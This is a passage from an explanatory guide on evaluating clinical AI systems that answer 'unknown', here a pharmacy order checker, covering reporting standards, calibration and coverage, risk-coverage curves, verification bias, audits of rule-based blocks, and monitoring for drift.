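STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests. Under the 2015 version, researchers should explain how they handled indeterminate results from both the test under study and the reference test that supplies the right answers. The EQUATOR Network's guide also recommends reporting how often such results occurred and why, and how often people failed to complete the test.

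Shinkins and colleagues looked at 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies and found that only 35% of the studies reported inconclusive results adequately. Studies also differ in how they treat these results. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (Luo and Wang, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of AI for another eye disease. Most left out ungradable photographs, but one counted them as referrals and another put them in a separate class.

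*CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a study of 59 dental scans, counts an AI's "N/A" answers as errors and cites STARD for this intention-to-diagnose rule. STARD does not require the rule, and the EQUATOR Network lists it as one option among several. The study separately reports how often the AI gave a definite answer. The AI gave no reason for answering "N/A", so a dentist could not tell whether another scan would help.

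STARD-AI, a version of STARD for studies of AI, appeared in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It adds items specific to AI, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that the extra length may discourage researchers from using it.

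Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) says that STARD-AI and similar guidelines only partly cover this. Its own 44 items include the exact prompt and the settings that control randomness. For an order checker, researchers should also report how often resubmitting an order changes the result between "unknown" and "cleared". Soccio and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this variation because they asked GPT-5 about each mass only once.

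### Calibration on answered orders

Researchers often check calibration only on the cases that a system answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) does this with a common measure, expected calibration error. The measure groups answers with similar confidence scores, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

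The same calculation works for the risk of harm. Suppose another hospital's AI scores every order but reports "unknown" instead of the score when it has little evidence. Between January and June, the hospital starts using many new drugs.

| 1,000 orders a month | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 1% | 800, of which 8 harmful | 400, of which 4 harmful |
| Scored 70% | 100, of which 70 harmful | 100, of which 70 harmful |
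| Unknown, withheld score of 10% | 100, of which 20 harmful | 500, of which 100 harmful |
| Coverage | 90% | 50% |
| Calibration error, answered orders | 0 points | 0 points |
| Calibration error, all orders | 1 point | 5 points |

The AI's calibration on answered orders is perfect in both months because it withholds the scores that are wrong. But by June it leaves half of the orders unjudged, and staff have far more work. Calibration on answered orders doesn't reflect this change, so a monthly report should always show coverage too.

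Low coverage also leaves fewer answers to check. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* advises against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 answers. An AI that answers 40 orders without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 7%, since at that rate it would have roughly a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes.

### The curve of error against coverage

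A system can usually lower its error rate by answering fewer cases. The risk–coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting the error rate among the answered cases (risk) against the share of cases answered (coverage). To draw it, a researcher ranks the cases by the system's confidence and calculates the error rate among the most confident cases at every possible share, such as the top half.

The pharmacy's AI makes 50 errors on the 895 orders it answers, and would make 92 on all 1,000 if we forced it to guess as before. The table adds invented figures for lower coverage and for a rival AI.

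| Coverage | Pharmacy's AI, errors | Rival AI, errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 500 (1%) | 15 of 500 (3%) |
| 80% | 24 of 800 (3%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| 89.5% | 50 of 895 (5.6%) | 54 of 895 (6.0%) |
| 100% | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

The rival is better if the AI has to answer every order, but the pharmacy's AI is better if it can refer some orders to a person, because its confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are wrong.

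Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area means better performance. The area doesn't show whether two curves cross. It also gives great weight to errors made with high confidence, because they raise the error rate at almost every level of coverage. With 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident answer adds about ten times as much to the area as an error on the 500th. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes an alternative that multiplies accuracy by coverage to reduce the influence of the low-coverage end. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports the area together with the error rates at 80% and 90% coverage, which are more useful to a hospital that knows how many orders its pharmacists can review.

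Combining data can distort the curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divided its data into five parts and adjusted the confidence scores separately for each. It cautions that the area under the curve for the combined data can differ appreciably from the average of the five areas, because the same score can mean different things in different parts. A hospital has the same problem if it draws one curve from the scores of two versions of its AI.

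Another measure is the share of errors that a system avoids by not answering. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) calculates it as

(errors when answering everything − errors when allowed to defer) / errors when answering everything.

For the pharmacy, this is (92 − 50) / 92, or 46%. A system that never answered would score 100%, so this measure also needs to be reported with the coverage.

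The curve suits a pharmacy better if it plots the penalty for errors instead of their number, since a harmful order that goes through has a penalty of 100 and a blocked safe order only 20. It also helps to leave out orders that a rule bars. For example, the AI is highly confident that order C is safe, and it is right, but the pharmacy still can't fill it.

### Why a mixed score has nothing to match

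If a risk score of 30% is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 orders with that score should prove harmful, and the pharmacy can check whether they do. Suppose a designer instead builds a "hold score" that rises with the risk of harm, with gaps in the evidence and with signs that a rule bars the order. If the pharmacy collects 100 orders with a hold score of 30%, it can't tell from the score how many should prove harmful.

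| Type of order | Number | Harmful if filled | Evidence missing | Barred by a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known risk | 40 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Test missing | 40 | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| No authority | 20 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 40 | 20 |

The 30% score could be compared with 17%, 40% or 20%. None of these comparisons shows whether the score was right, because the event it predicts isn't specified.

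The designer could choose one event, such as "a pharmacist would hold this order". If pharmacists hold all 60 orders with a missing test or no authority, and half of the other 40, they hold 80% of orders. A score recalibrated to 80% would then be a real probability. But if the hospital later authorises the 20 prescribers, and pharmacists then fill their orders, the frequency falls to 60%, although no patient's risk has changed. The designer would have to recalibrate the score after every change of policy.

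### A separate check for each output

| Output | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Risk of harm | What happened to the patients, or an expert panel's judgement if the pharmacy blocked the order |
| Unknown | What the missing evidence showed when it arrived |
| Barred by a rule | How trained auditors read the same rule |

Blocked orders have no outcome because the patient never took the drug. A panel of pharmacists can judge these orders instead, but the panel should not see the AI's answer. Stahlmann and colleagues explain that experts who know a test's result when they decide on the right answer may make the test look more accurate than it is.

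Checking some answers more often than others also distorts measured accuracy. Suppose the panel reviews all 125 flagged orders but only a fifth of the cleared ones, and finds that one of the reviewed cleared orders is harmful and 153 are safe. These reviews alone give a sensitivity of 80/81, or 98.8%, and a specificity of 153/198, or 77.3%. If the pharmacy counts each reviewed cleared order five times, it recovers the true figures for answered orders, 94.1% and 94.4%.

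For unknown orders, the pharmacy should record whether the evidence it requested settled the case and compare the outcome with the guess the AI withheld. If those guesses are right 60% of the time, there is good reason to withhold them, but if they are right 95% of the time, about as often as the AI's definite answers, the AI is marking too many orders as unknown.

An AI may also say "unknown" too rarely. In *Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma*, a language model answered "uncertain" for only 16 of 1,136 patients, yet it fully agreed with the specialist in 71% of cases. Because there were so few "uncertain" answers, counting them as fractures instead of as no fracture made little difference. Sensitivity rose from 76.9% to 77.9%, and specificity fell from 66.8% to 64.3%. To find cases where its AI should have answered "unknown", the pharmacy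 should look through the AI's wrong answers for orders that lacked a test or were unlike past orders.

Patient outcomes can't show whether the system applied a prohibition correctly. If the pharmacy had filled order C, the patient would probably have been fine, but blocking it was still correct. Two auditors should independently read the rule and the facts for a sample of orders. The sample should include allowed orders as well as blocked ones, so the auditors can find prohibitions that the system missed. If they check 300 allowed orders and find no violation, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of allowed orders break a rule. If the auditors disagree, whoever is responsible for the rule should clarify it.

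The hospital should also track overrides and appeals, separately for unknowns and prohibitions. Overriding an unknown means filling the order without the missing evidence, while overriding a prohibition means that someone with authority lifted it. In an appeal, a prescriber asks someone else to reconsider the hold. A high override rate may mean that the holds are wrong or that people are careless, so somebody has to check a sample. If few prescribers appeal, they may accept the decisions or may not know how to challenge them.

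### Signs of failure over time

**A growing share of unknowns.** The pharmacy's AI marks 10.5% of orders as unknown. With 7,000 orders a week, the weekly share would usually vary by chance between about 9.8% and 11.2%, if the orders are independent. If it stays above that range for several weeks, the pharmacy should investigate, starting with the recorded reasons. A rise in missing kidney results suggests a problem at the laboratory or in its database, while a rise in unfamiliar orders suggests new drugs or new kinds of patients. A sudden fall should also be checked, because the part of the system that detects unknowns may have stopped working.

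**A warning can be worth keeping even when nearly all overrides of it are justified.** Suppose doctors override 90 of 100 warnings, and a review finds that 87 of the overrides were justified. The hospital also has to count the ten warnings that doctors followed. If eight of those prevented harm, then 11 of the 100 warnings were real, including the three that doctors wrongly overrode. At the pharmacy's costs, a full review is worthwhile when more than 5% of warnings are real, so the hospital should keep this warning and look for a way to exclude the 89 false alarms. A more precise check of dates could have excluded false alarms from the Belgian alerts about blood thinners.

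If senior doctors lift a prohibition in 95 of 100 cases, the auditors should read their reasons. If the same reason keeps appearing, the hospital can write it into the rule as an exception, and if the prescribers had authority all along, the hospital should correct the staff list. But the senior doctors may be approving requests without reading them, and relaxing the rule would then make a real danger easier to miss. To find out, the hospital can have a second doctor judge a sample of these requests without seeing the first decision.
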